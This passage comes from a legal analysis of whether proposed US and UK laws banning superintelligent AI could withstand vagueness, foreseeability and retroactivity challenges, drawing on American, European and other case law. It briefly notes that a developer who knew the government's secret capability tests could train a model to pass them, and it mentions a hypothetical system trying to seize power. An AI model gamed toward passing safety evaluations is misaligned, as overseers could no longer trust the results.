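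The same opinion bears on Reason's complaint that the Ban Act would outlaw AI already in use. The justices wrote that if a state court read the village's ordinance to forbid the sale of every kind of pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could argue that the village never meant to cover them, but not that the ordinance was vague. The same reasoning would apply to a company whose current model plainly has one of the Ban Act's precursor traits.

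### Matters of degree and imagined cases

One line of decisions lets legislatures use words such as "unreasonable" and leaves the defendant to judge them correctly. It begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Edmund Nash v. United States* (1913), a case under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, which forbade only undue restraints of trade. Quimbee's *Nash v. United States*, a summary for law students, explains that the government prosecuted two companies, one that sold turpentine and one that stored it, whose managers had allegedly conspired to force out their competitors. The defendants objected that an honest businessman could go to prison because a jury drew the line in a different place. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that in many parts of the law a person's fate "depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. He gave the example of homicide, in which the same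 fatal act may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous common experience shows it to be in the circumstances the person knew about.

Boyce Motor Lines v. United States (1952) applied this reasoning to a technical regulation. Federal rules required drivers of trucks carrying explosives or inflammable liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A company sent carbon bisulphide through the Holland Tunnel, where the load exploded and injured about 60 people. The Court upheld the charge. Its decision lets the law put the risk of breaking the law on anyone who deliberately comes close to doing so. The Court also read the rule to require proof that a safer practicable route existed, and that the company either knew of it or wilfully failed to look for one.

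Both decisions assume that people can estimate the danger. Truckers knew what carbon bisulphide did, and they could consult a map. Engineers have no common experience for estimating whether a training run will produce superintelligence, because nobody has done it before. The Boyce rule could well still apply to a company that announces superintelligence as its goal, since the company is approaching the line on purpose, even if it cannot see exactly where the line is.

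The other line of decisions began in 2015 with Johnson v. United States, in which the Supreme Court held a clause of the Armed Career Criminal Act void. The Act lengthened the sentence of anyone caught with a gun after three "violent" felonies, and the clause counted any felony that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. Under earlier rulings, judges could not consider what the defendant had actually done. They had to imagine the ordinary way of committing that type of crime and decide how risky it was. *Vagueness as Impossibility* attributes the clause's failure to two problems combined: nobody knew how to measure the risk of a type of crime or how much risk was enough.

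In Sessions v. Dimaya (2018), the Supreme Court struck down similar wording in a law that made deportation almost automatic. In United States v. Davis (2019), it did the same to a law on using guns in violent crimes. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in Davis, called it "an extraordinary event" to strike down for vagueness a 33-year-old law that was often used in prosecutions (TheBlaze, *Gorsuch sides with liberal justices to rule gun violence law unconstitutional*).

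The two lines of cases can be reconciled. In Johnson, the Court quoted Holmes's remark about matters of degree with approval and said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. Congress may therefore ask a jury to decide whether an actual training run was too dangerous. A law that makes guilt depend on an event the court has to imagine is much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge.

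In United States v. Williams (2008), the Supreme Court distinguished a vague standard from a fact that is hard to prove. Congress had made it a crime to offer material in a way that reflected the belief, or was meant to make others believe, that it was child pornography. The Court upheld the law. What somebody believed can be hard to prove, but juries decide such questions every day. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a statute is vague when it is unclear what the incriminating fact *is*. If the fact is clear but the evidence is doubtful, the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt protects the defendant. As examples of vague laws, the Court cited those that made guilt depend on whether conduct was "annoying" or "indecent" without defining those words.

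The computation limit that Scher and colleagues propose would pass this test, even if a breach were hard to prove. A ban on systems with "excessive" intelligence would fail, because even with every test result, prosecutors would not know what they had to prove.

### Viability and anatomical landmarks

Colautti v. Franklin is perhaps the closest precedent to a superintelligence case. Pennsylvania required a doctor performing an abortion to use the method most likely to save the fetus if the fetus "is viable" or there was "sufficient reason to believe" that it "may be viable". Viability, like superintelligence, is a capacity. A doctor had to estimate it in advance from indirect signs such as fetal weight and age, and it depended partly on outside circumstances such as the quality of the nearest hospital.

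The U.S. Supreme Court's *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) holds void a criminal provision that depended on doctors' judgements about viability, describing it as little more than "a trap for those who act in good faith". The doctors who testified disagreed about what viability meant. One put it at a 5% chance of survival, then said 2% or 3% would be enough. Two others said 10%, and a fourth thought any fixed percentage was misleading. The statute also left unclear whether "sufficient reason" meant sufficient in the judgement of the doctor in the room or of a panel of experts. A doctor who made an honest mistake could still be guilty, because the prosecution did not have to show any fault in the judgement about viability.

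Much of this applies to superintelligence. AI researchers disagree about which abilities would make a system superintelligent, and even those who agree may disagree about how to measure them. Pennsylvania's separate category of fetuses that "may be viable" resembles the Ban Act's category of traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Both categories cover a range of unknown size below a threshold that is itself uncertain. The Ban Act is clearer in one respect, because it names six traits, while the Pennsylvania law did not explain "may be" at all.

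The justices in that case were strict partly because the law threatened what was then a constitutional right to abortion, and in 2022 the Court held that there is no such right. There is no constitutional right to build a superintelligence either, so a government lawyer would argue that an AI company deserves less protection than the Pennsylvania doctors got. But the Court's reasoning about disagreement among experts and punishment without fault doesn't depend on the right to abortion.

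Congress avoided the same result with the Partial-Birth Abortion Ban Act, which the Supreme Court upheld by five votes to four in Gonzales v. Carhart (2007). The Act made one method of late abortion a crime and defined it by points on the body rather than by a judgement about viability. The doctor had to deliver a living fetus until its whole head, or in a breech delivery any part of its trunk past the navel, was outside the mother. The doctor also had to intend this from the start and then carry out a separate act that killed the fetus. Doctors therefore knew that they did not violate the Act if they never delivered the fetus as far as the landmark, or did so only by accident.

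The Ban Act's limit of 10²⁵ training operations is the closest AI equivalent to an anatomical landmark. An engineer can tell when training is approaching the limit and stop before reaching it. A published score on a fixed test would also be a landmark, although a laboratory learns the score only after at least some of the training. Under an intent requirement like Carhart's, a company that built superintelligence while trying to build a weaker model would not be guilty of developing it. Congress could still require the company to report the model and shut it down.

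### Challenges, narrowing and lenity

A laboratory would prefer to challenge the ban before starting a training run than to learn at trial whether the ban is too vague to enforce. A challenge that early is usually a facial challenge, a claim that the law is invalid for everyone. In an as-applied challenge, the defendant argues only that the law is too vague to cover what she did.

*Hoffman Estates* made facial challenges very hard to win. Unless the law reaches constitutionally protected conduct, the challenger must show that it is vague in all of its applications, and someone who has clearly broken it cannot argue that it is vague as applied to others. The Ban Act would easily survive this test, because its definition would clearly cover a machine that outperformed every living expert at everything. But according to the Congressional Research Service, *Johnson* appeared to reject the test.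 The majority wrote that the Court's past holdings "squarely contradict" the idea that a few clear cases are enough to save a vague law. One federal trial court has since concluded that a facial challenge may be possible, even where speech is not involved, if a law carries a high risk of arbitrary enforcement. The precursor provision seems the most likely target, since several companies may be violating it at once and prosecutors would have to choose among them.

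As-applied challenges are more common, and their outcome depends heavily on who the defendant is. Federal law bars an "unlawful user" of drugs from possessing a gun. A federal appeals court remarked that a frail grandmother who had taken marijuana for a chronic illness the day before would have a different case from a long-term heroin user. Another court held a machine-gun ban too vague to apply to the lead rifle instructor of a state police force, because he could not have known whether his supervisor's approval was enough "authority" to possess one. Similarly, a hospital that downloads a model and runs it for its radiologists might succeed with a vagueness argument that would fail for the company that trained the model.

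Before striking a law down, a court will try to read it narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025) collects examples. In Skilling v. United States, the Supreme Court limited the crime of depriving others of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks. In Van Buren v. United States, it refused to read a hacking law so broadly that "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity" would be a crime. Bond v. United States concerned a woman charged with using a chemical weapon because she put caustic chemicals on things her husband's lover was likely to touch. The statute's definition literally covered her conduct, but the Court read it in light of its purpose of dealing with warfare and terrorism.

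Bond would help anyone prosecuted over a poker program that bluffs. Fischer v. United States (2024), an appeal by a man charged over the attack on the Capitol, would help defendants challenge the six precursor traits. The law in that case banned destroying evidence and then banned "otherwise" obstructing an official proceeding. The Court limited the second ban to conduct like the specific examples before it. If the six traits turn out to be examples rather than a complete list, a judge could use the same method to exclude cheaper computation, which has little in common with hacking or deception.

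Courts can save a vague law by interpreting it, but only within limits. In Davis, the government asked the Court to save the gun law by looking at what each defendant had done, and the majority refused because the text did not allow it. The majority added that courts narrow criminal laws to save them but do not widen them. *Vagueness as Impossibility* argues that saving vague laws by interpretation is inconsistent, because if a vague law is bad for handing the legislature's job to somebody else, it is odd to fix it by letting judges and agencies do that job. The objection has some force, but a judge's interpretation at least binds the next prosecutor. It does little for the first defendant, who had to act before the judge explained the law.

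Under the rule of lenity, if a criminal law still has two plausible meanings after a court has tried every other method of interpretation, the court adopts the milder one for the defendant. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1820 that strict reading of penal laws was "perhaps not much less old than construction itself". In United States v. Santos (2008), four justices used the rule to read the "proceeds" of a crime as profits rather than gross receipts. For the Ban Act, the milder reading of "human cognitive performance" would probably be the performance of the best human experts. Because lenity is only a rule of interpretation, Congress can override it by writing more clearly or by telling courts not to use it.

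### Whether software is speech

If a ban restricts speech, courts will apply the stricter vagueness test and allow broader challenges. A research paper about a training method is speech, and a law that made publishing it a crime would face the strictest review. Source code, the instructions that programmers write, can get less protection. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech, since programmers read it to exchange ideas, but noted that it also makes a machine do something. Congress could restrict the program because of what it did, as long as the restriction served a substantial interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

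Running a training job on 50,000 chips is further from speech than anything in Corley. It uses electricity to produce the model's weights, a file of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can read, so a court would probably treat a limit on the size of the run as a rule about conduct. Publishing the weights is a harder case, because researchers study one another's models and a company could argue that the release is part of a scientific exchange.

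Prosecutors could also use speech as evidence even if the law does not ban it. Hoffman Estates let shops sell *High Times*, but a shop that displayed the magazine beside its pipes made it easy to show that the pipes were for drug use. A company's essays about its plan to build superintelligence could similarly help prove intent. Even when a law does restrict speech, a defendant whose conduct it clearly covers cannot challenge it as vague on the ground that it is unclear in other people's cases. The Supreme Court held this in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), which concerned a ban on giving training and expert advice to terrorist groups.

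Reading a law narrowly to save it is more controversial when the law restricts speech. In United States v. Hansen (2023), the Court upheld a law against "encouraging" illegal immigration by reading the word to mean something close to soliciting or assisting a crime. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, agreed with the two dissenting justices that the Court had departed from ordinary interpretation to avoid striking the law down. Someone who reads only the statute still sees the word "encourage" and may keep quiet. Similarly, an AI researcher who reads a ban on "developing" superintelligence might withhold a paper that no court would punish.

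### Disputes over the doctrine

Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that the vagueness doctrine has little basis in the text or history of the Constitution. In his view, the early cases said to have established it involved ambiguous statutes, and the judges were applying lenity. He compares the modern doctrine to "substantive due process", the much-criticized practice of striking down laws under a clause that mentions only procedure. If a majority adopted his view, defendants charged under a vague congressional ban could rely only on lenity.

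Justice Neil Gorsuch, who is also committed to the Constitution's original meaning, has defended the doctrine on historical grounds. He cast a deciding vote in Dimaya and wrote the opinion in Davis. *Vagueness as Impossibility* disputes his history. It agrees that due process once required clear notice, but says this requirement applied to the document charging a person with a crime, not to the statute. Its own theory relies on an older principle, from an English case of 1610, that a law cannot compel the impossible. The theory rejects laws that depend on unknowable facts or on other people's purely subjective impressions, such as whether passers-by feel annoyed, but accepts laws that hold people to the standards of some community. The article also suggests that the Supreme Court reconsider its two latest vagueness rulings, which do not fit the theory.

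McCarl describes a more practical confusion in which criminal laws supposedly get a stricter test, but most have an intent element, which supposedly loosens it. He also points out that vagueness raises different concerns in rules for people's conduct than in rules for officials' decisions. A definition of superintelligence in a criminal ban would serve as both kinds of rule, since engineers would consult it before training and prosecutors would consult it afterwards.

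Recent decisions have not changed the tests for vagueness. In United States v. Hemani, decided on 18 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government could not prosecute a Texas marijuana smoker under the law against gun possession by drug users. The justices relied on the right to bear arms, not on the vagueness of "user", according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Backs Right of Some Drug Users to Possess Guns* (2026). Constitution US's online list *Supreme Court Cases* connects three other cases from 2025 and 2026 with vagueness, all about the gun statute in Davis. Delligatti concerned a clause that Davis had left in force, while Hewitt and Bowe concerned prisoners whose convictions Davis had put in doubt.

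### The wording of the Ban Act under these tests

A defence lawyer would attack four phrases in the summary by Sanders and Casar as vague. The introduced bill changed two of them. It covers a system that "exceeds" human ability in "most" domains or tasks, and this wording affects how likely the two phrases are to survive a vagueness challenge.

A ban on systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance has the same defect as Oklahoma's "current rate". Human performance varies, and the phrase does not identify which level a system must reach. The range is also far wider than in Connally, where the best-paid labourer on the bridges earned about twice as much as the worst-paid. Many adults cannot prove any theorem, while a few can prove very hard ones. "Human-level" also has no settled technical meaning that could make the phrase definite, because some tests compare a model with ordinary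 volunteers and others with specialists.

The phrase would probably still survive a vagueness challenge. The judges in Connally had no basis for choosing one wage over another, but a judge reading the Ban Act has the word "superintelligence", which suggests the top of the human range. She could hold that the system must outperform leading experts, and the rule of lenity would support that reading. The reading is easier under the introduced bill, because a system that only matches people is hard to call *super*intelligent. It would remain unclear whether a model that makes as many mistakes as a good lawyer but works a thousand times faster would "exceed" the lawyer.

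The defence's best precedent for challenging the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" is an old case that Connally cites with approval. Congress had made it a crime for streetcar companies in Washington to run too few cars to carry passengers "without crowding", and an appeals court struck the law down because juries could disagree about whether the same car was crowded. "Broad" is about as vague as "crowded". But the Supreme Court has since said in Johnson that standards of degree are acceptable when a jury applies them to something real. A finished model is real, and examiners can test it on a thousand tasks and count how many it can do.

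This phrase would therefore probably survive a facial challenge. It could still fail as applied to a particular defendant, such as a company whose model was superb at mathematics and programming but mediocre at everything else. "Most" is an improvement because it at least means more than half, but the bill would need to list the tasks to be counted.

Gun law gives the government some support in defending the phrase "can easily be modified." Federal law has long covered weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. In Bondi v. VanDerStok (2025), the Supreme Court upheld on its face a regulation applying that law to some kits of gun parts. A person who had never seen one of the kits had turned it into a gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The Court was interpreting the statute, not ruling on vagueness, but the decision shows that a court can make "easily" somewhat more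 definite by measuring the time, tools and skill a conversion takes.

With an AI model, the method of conversion may not exist when the company releases the model. Somebody may discover six months later that a cheap round of extra training doubles the model's abilities. If guilt depended on that discovery, the company could not have known before the release that it was breaking the law. A court could uphold the phrase by limiting it to methods that were known to the public or the company at the time of release. Without such a limit, the phrase would probably be void as applied to a developer that did not foresee what others would do with its model. A developer that had tried the modification and seen the result before releasing the model could not make that argument.

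The phrase **"sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity"** is the most likely to fail. As with the UK Bill's definition, whether a system qualifies depends on its resources and on society's defences, and the phrase specifies neither. The government would rely on Williams to argue that the system either could disempower humanity or couldn't, and that the jury must acquit if the evidence is uncertain. But a court would first have to invent a scenario in which to judge the system, much as the judges in Johnson had to imagine a typical burglary. Experts would disagree about the outcome at least as much as the Pennsylvania doctors did about viability.

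"Disempowerment" is also unclear, because people might lose power in a violent coup or by handing over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back. The summary's example of "undermining the U.S. government" makes this worse, since some people would say that everyday criticism from newspapers and opposition parties undermines the government. Under Fischer's method, a judge could read "undermining" alongside "overthrowing" and limit it to something similarly serious. That would address the speech problem, but it would leave open how to measure a system's chances of causing disempowerment.

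The phrase might still support a conviction if a system had seriously tried to seize power and nearly succeeded, because the jury could then judge a real event. Even if a court struck down the phrase, the rest of the ban might survive, because the two branches of the definition are alternatives and courts often remove the invalid part of a law and keep the rest. For example, prosecutors still use the clause of the gun statute that survived Davis.

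## European and international decisions on defining crimes in advance

British judges could not strike down the UK Bill the way American judges might strike down part of the Ban Act. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a British court must read an Act of Parliament in line with the European Convention on Human Rights as far as the wording allows. If that is not possible, the court can declare that the Act conflicts with the Convention, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. A court can usually set aside a minister's regulations, however.

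Anyone who loses in the British courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decides whether the conviction violated the legality principle in Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court generally judges the conviction rather than the statute itself, so a laboratory would struggle to get a ruling before it trained a system. The process is also slow. In 2011 the court ruled on the financier George Soros's conviction over shares he had bought in 1988.

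### Accessible and foreseeable law

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a criminal law to be accessible, so that people can find it, and foreseeable, so that they can tell what will make them liable. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights repeated that "law" here includes court decisions as well as statutes. A loosely worded statute can therefore become foreseeable over time as judges interpret it.

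In Kokkinakis v. Greece (1993), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Greek law against proselytism, which the law defined to include any direct or indirect attempt to intrude on the beliefs of someone of another faith by certain improper means. Greek courts had convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, after he visited the wife of an Orthodox church cantor in 1986 and talked to her about religion. The European court found that the conviction violated his freedom of religion but not Article 7, because Greek courts had published a settled body of decisions on what the offence covered. No such decisions would exist for the first prosecution under a superintelligence ban.

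S.W. v. United Kingdom (1995) concerned a change in case law. For centuries English law had held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. S.W. raped his wife in September 1990. The Court of Appeal abolished the immunity in another man's case in March 1991, and a jury convicted S.W. the following month. The Strasbourg court unanimously found no violation, holding that judges may clarify an offence from case to case if the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. English courts had been narrowing the immunity for years, and the Strasbourg court also stressed how debasing rape is. Neither point applies easily to AI, because training a large model is lawful, and often celebrated, until a ban takes effect.

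### The professional's duty to take advice

In 1988 local pharmacists instigated the prosecution of Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager in Sens, in central France, for selling vitamin C, hydrogen peroxide, surgical alcohol, inhalers and mineral supplements. Only pharmacists could sell medicinal products, which the Public Health Code defined as substances "presented for treating or preventing disease" or products given to restore, correct or modify bodily functions. The second part of this definition is so broad that it might cover coffee if read literally.

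French appeal courts disagreed about goods of this kind. The court in Douai classified vitamin C as a medicine in April 1987 but decided the opposite in February 1988. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the court did, found a violation by fifteen votes to nine. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It held that doubt about borderline products was acceptable if the definition was "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases". France's highest criminal court had also been consistent since at least 1957, never upholding a decision that such a product was not a medicine. The European Court said that professionals can be expected to take special care over the risks of their work, and that with legal advice Cantoni should have seen that he "ran a real risk of prosecution". It did not require him to have known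 that he was guilty.

The French government argued that listing every medicine was not feasible because there were thousands of products and the range changed almost daily. A minister defending a broad definition of superintelligence would make the same argument. The court accepted that laws normally use general categories and declined to say whether a list would have been better.

Soros v. France extended this reasoning. In 1988 Soros learned of a plan to take control of the French bank Société Générale. He traded in its shares and made $2.28 million within weeks, according to Tamietti's *Le Principe de Légalité aux Termes de l'Article 7* (2015). The insider-trading law applied to people who held privileged information through their profession or duties. Soros had no contract with the bank, and French courts had until then convicted only people with a professional link to the target company.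 The stock-market regulator had concluded that no precedent covered such a case and that the law's text did not clearly separate lawful from unlawful trading. A court convicted him anyway in 2002. An appeal reduced his fine from €2.2 million to €940,507, according to The Irish Times' *Soros bid to quash insider trading conviction fails* (2011).

The Strasbourg court upheld the conviction by four votes to three. The majority considered the earlier cases close enough for Soros to know, or at least suspect, that his conduct was wrong. Courthouse News quotes the court as saying that "he should have been particularly prudent", since he was a famous institutional investor and there was no comparable precedent. Northeastern University School of Law's *ECHR Rejects Soros' Complaint of Unfair Prosecution for Insider Trading* (2011) describes this as a test of foreseeability that depends on the individual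 and the context.

Judges Villiger, Yudkivska and Nussberger dissented because they found the law ambiguous. Tamietti sets out the case for their view: reasonable doubt about the law's meaning should have counted in favour of the accused, and the legislature could have written it more precisely. He thinks that even with good legal advice, Soros probably could not have known whether the trades were lawful. He reads the majority as requiring a person who sees a risk that an act is illegal to refrain from it or accept the consequences. This resembles the American rule that someone who deliberately acts close to the limit of the law may bear the risk of breaking it, but the American cases mostly concerned people who could tell roughly where that limit was.

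The dissenters seem to have the better argument on the facts, since it is odd to expect an investor to guess that a law covers a trade when the regulator cannot tell. But the majority's approach would help British prosecutors. Under it, an AI company could not defend itself by arguing that the prosecution was new, because that would be a reason for the company to have been more careful. Tamietti notes that the court has also refused to treat the absence of case law as a violation in itself, since every law must be applied for a first time. The company could still point out that Soros had earlier insider-trading cases to learn from, while nobody has ever stood trial for building a superintelligence.

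American courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses, but they have struck down vague laws that applied to professionals. The Supreme Court voided Pennsylvania's rule on fetal viability partly because doctors disagreed about what viability meant. In *Cantoni*, the defendant lost at the European Court of Human Rights even though appeal courts had disagreed about the law. One reason for the difference is that the European court asks what a particular defendant could foresee, while an American court also asks whether the law gives police and prosecutors too much freedom. Another is that an international court usually accepts a national court's reading of its own law. In *Case of Georgouleas and Nestoras v. Greece* (2020), the European court also found no violation in fines for market manipulation under a law that forbade spreading false information "in any way", wording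 the legislature had chosen to cover as many methods as possible.

Tamietti argues that the European Court of Human Rights is stricter about how crimes are defined than its standard phrases suggest. The court uses nearly the same formula when a state restricts privacy or protest, but in criminal cases it examines the law's wording and earlier decisions much more closely.

### Negligence, nuisance and unfinished statutes

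The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to carelessness. A 2005 directive required member states to punish ships that polluted the sea intentionally, recklessly or by "serious negligence". Intertanko, an association of tanker owners, objected that "serious negligence" was undefined. In 2008 the court replied that every member state's legal system already used the concept of negligence, and that serious negligence meant a patent breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met, given his knowledge and abilities. National laws would fill in the details. The ruling would help a drafter who wanted to punish serious carelessness in AI development, although courts can draw on centuries of practice to decide what a careful captain does, and AI development has no comparable history.

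*Misra* (2004) raised the same issue in England. Two junior doctors failed to recognise a serious infection in a man who had just had knee surgery, and he died. The jury could convict them of manslaughter only if it found their negligence so bad that it was criminal. The defence argued that this test was circular, because the conduct was a crime if the jury thought it should be one. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions, reasoning that the jury decides as a matter of fact whether the negligence was gross, and if it was, the conduct was criminal. The defence's complaint has some force because "gross" has no precise threshold, but after *Misra* an English court is very unlikely to reject a superintelligence offence merely because it refers to what a reasonable developer would have done.

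English judges are much less willing to stretch an offence. In *Rimmington* (2005), one man had posted hundreds of racist letters to individual people. In a case heard with it, another man had posted an envelope of salt to a friend as a joke, and when it leaked, a sorting office closed for fear of anthrax. Prosecutors charged both men with public nuisance. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the old offence was clear enough but required harm to the public as a group, which letters to separate people did not cause. The salt could cause such harm, but prosecutors had not proved that the sender should have expected it to leak. If the UK Bill forbids "operating" a superintelligent system, a judge who followed *Rimmington* would be reluctant to convict someone who only stored one.

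Canada's test is the easiest to satisfy. In R v. Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society (1992), pharmacists were accused of conspiring to lessen competition "unduly". The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the law. It held that a law is too vague only if it gives no adequate basis for legal debate, meaning that judges cannot reason from its words to a decision. Citizens must be able to see an area of risk, but courts can settle the exact boundary later.

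Germany demands the most of its legislature. Article 103(2) of its constitution allows punishment only if a law defined the offence before the act. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts broad wording if judges have made it more precise, but requires parliament itself to decide the main outlines of what is criminal. In 2016 it struck down part of a beef-labelling law that threatened up to a year in prison for breaching EU rules but let a ministry decide which breaches were crimes. The UK draft gives more guidance than the beef law did, because it lists precursors that the Home Secretary must include. German judges would probably still reject the Home Secretary's power to create serious offences by adding accelerants. British judges have no equivalent rule and would ask only whether the published regulations were clear.

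Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, forbids extending the definitions of crimes by analogy and requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, which international law does not generally require. The Statute does not make building AI a crime. If states ever agreed to prosecute the building of superintelligence internationally, Article 22 would be the obvious model, but it would be hard to reconcile with a deliberately open definition of the crime.

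### Clause 3 of the UK Bill

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by its power to defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under *Cantoni*, the definition must be clear in the large majority of cases, and whether it is depends on which cases a court counts. Nearly all AI systems in Britain plainly could not defeat the army, so the definition is clear in most cases if a court counts them all. But prosecutors would not charge the makers of plainly harmless systems, and among the few most capable systems in the world, the doubtful cases might well be the majority. *Cantoni* does not settle which systems to count. Under the same decision, however, foreseeability depends partly on "the number and status of those to whom it is addressed", which favours looking at the leading laboratories.

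Legal advice would also help less than it did in *Cantoni*, where a lawyer could read thirty years of decisions. The government would know more than any lawyer about whether a system qualified, but the draft limits what it can share. Clause 25 lets inspectors test a company's system without the company watching and forbid the company to keep the detailed results. The Home Secretary may release only general conclusions. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a developer that knew the test could train its model to pass. But a company could be tried over a fact that officials had measured and withheld from it.

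Under the majority's approach in *Soros*, it might be enough that the company suspected the truth. A laboratory that sets out to build a system capable of overpowering a state could hardly claim to be surprised by clause 3. One that builds a general assistant, and learns from the indictment that the assistant could disable police communications, has a much stronger case. It could cite a 1981 decision, described by Tamietti, in which Italy's Constitutional Court struck down *plagio*, the crime of reducing another person to "total subjection". The court did so because nobody could verify whether this had happened or identify what actions would bring it about. The comparison is imperfect because experts could test some of the abilities in clause 3, but they would have difficulty verifying the whole clause.

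The European Court of Human Rights would therefore probably accept clause 3 in a prosecution for intentionally developing a prohibited system. It is most likely to find a violation if the accused did not intend to develop one and the decisive facts were secret. A Canadian court would very likely accept the clause in both cases, because lawyers can argue sensibly about what "serious damage" to national security means.

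### Laws that reach into the past

Article 7's rule against retroactive punishment applies to heavier penalties as well as to new crimes. In Welch v. United Kingdom (1995), a British court had imprisoned a drug dealer and had also confiscated his profits under a statute that took effect after his offences. Britain argued that confiscation was not punishment, but the European Court of Human Rights disagreed and found a violation.

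Article 7 also benefits defendants when the law becomes milder between the offence and the final judgment. As Tamietti explains, the court's 2009 judgment in Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2) requires the judge to apply the milder version.

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws. In Calder v. Bull (1798), Justice Samuel Chase wrote that this covers laws that make an innocent past act criminal, make a past crime more serious, increase its punishment, or change the rules of evidence to make conviction easier. American defendants have no general right to the milder law when the law changes after their offense. Under a federal statute, penalties for past violations survive a law's repeal unless Congress says otherwise, so someone who violated the Ban Act's temporary pause could still go to prison after the pause ended. German law similarly exempts temporary laws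 from its milder-law rule, because people would otherwise ignore them as the expiry date approached.

The American clause restrains legislatures, but judges can also change the law after the event. In 1960 two Black students sat down at a drugstore lunch counter in Columbia, South Carolina, and stayed when the manager asked them to leave. The trespass law forbade entering after a notice not to enter, and they had seen no such notice before they went in. The state's supreme court upheld their convictions by reading the law to cover staying as well. In Bouie v. City of Columbia (1964), the US Supreme Court reversed because the new reading was unexpected and had no support in earlier law. Applying it to the students denied them due process, much as a retroactive statute would.

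Rogers v. Tennessee (2001) limited that protection. Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man who died 15 months later. Under an old common law rule, a death more than a year and a day after the injury could not be murder. Tennessee's supreme court abolished the rule in Rogers's own case and upheld his conviction. The US Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, holding that the rule's end was foreseeable because other states had been abandoning it for years as medicine improved. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that this let judges do what the Constitution forbids a legislature to do.

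The two cases matter to a ban that leaves judges to interpret phrases like "exceeds human cognitive ability." If one court ruled in 2028 that this meant exceeding the best experts, and another ruled in 2030 that it meant exceeding the average adult, *Bouie* would protect a company that had relied on the first ruling. The company's position would be much weaker if the first court to interpret the phrase chose the average adult, because the company could have foreseen that reading.

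### Models trained before, during and after a change in the law

If a company trained a model before a ban and kept it afterward, neither the US nor the UK could punish the training, but the US could punish keeping the model and the UK could punish running it. In Samuels v. McCurdy (1925), the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia ban on possessing alcohol even for a man who had bought his lawfully before the ban, because the penalty was for continuing to possess it. According to Reason, the Ban Act forbids possession of a system with a precursor trait, so keeping such a model could be a crime from the day the ban took effect. The UK draft has no offence of possession. A company that left the model unused on a disk would commit no crime under clauses 7 or 9, although the Home Secretary might be able to order its deletion under the emergency power in clause 29. If the company kept running the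 model, and the model met the definition in clause 3, each day of running it would be a new offence under clause 10.

The same clause covers a training run that begins before the start date and continues after it. If the run falls within clause 7, continuing it after that date is a crime, and the daily fines on a company can begin. The weeks of training before that date cannot form part of the offence. In Veeber v. Estonia (No. 2) (2003), the Strasbourg court found a violation where national judges had convicted a businessman of a continuing tax crime based partly on acts he committed before they were criminal. Prosecutors could still use a plan written before the ban to show what the company intended when it continued the run.

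A training run already under way when the law takes effect is harder to judge under a numerical limit. Suppose ten thousand chips need about 29 days to reach the Ban Act's limit of 10²⁵ operations, and the law takes effect after day 20. The laboratory then has about nine days before it reaches the limit if the earlier operations count, and 29 if they do not. Neither reading would be retroactive, because the laboratory can still stop in time. The first fits better with Stan's description of the limit, which concerns the computation used to train the whole system. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that says whether earlier operations count.

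Clause 40 of the UK draft would bring the Bill into force three months after it receives royal assent and becomes law. That is ample time for developers to stop a training run, but it may be too short to learn the rules. The precursor rules in clause 14 would forbid nothing until the Home Secretary made regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for making them. The main offence in clause 7, which carries a life sentence, would still apply, with only clause 3 to define superintelligence. The least precisely worded part of the Bill would therefore take effect first. The protections for people who report their own accidents could also arrive late, because clause 23 allows six months for those. The Home Secretary can avoid this by making the regulations early, since British law generally lets ministers make regulations under an Act before it comes into force. A safer draft would delay each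 offence until the regulations it depends on had been public for some time.

A government might also lower a threshold after a model is finished. The completed training would remain lawful, but the law is less clear if the threshold serves only as evidence, as the test scores under clause 13 of the UK draft would. Using a score published in June to help convict a developer for work done in March would make the offence easier to prove without changing its definition. The US Supreme Court refused to let a change of that kind apply retroactively in Carmell v. Texas (2000), where the state had stopped requiring other evidence to support a victim's testimony. The Strasbourg court generally allows new procedural rules to apply at once, so a British defendant would have less protection than an American one.

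The last possibility is that nobody realises a model is superintelligent until a year after its release, when somebody finds a new use for it. The law has not changed, so the bar on retroactive crimes does not help the developer. To defend its conduct over the past year, the developer has to rely on the mental element, and clause 8 tells the court to consider what the developer could foresee with the information it had. Once the developer knows, it has to withdraw the model. If it finds out on Monday and needs until Wednesday to withdraw the model safely from the hospitals that use it, on a literal reading it commits an offence on Tuesday, because clause 9 makes no allowance for an orderly shutdown.

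### The definition of the penalty

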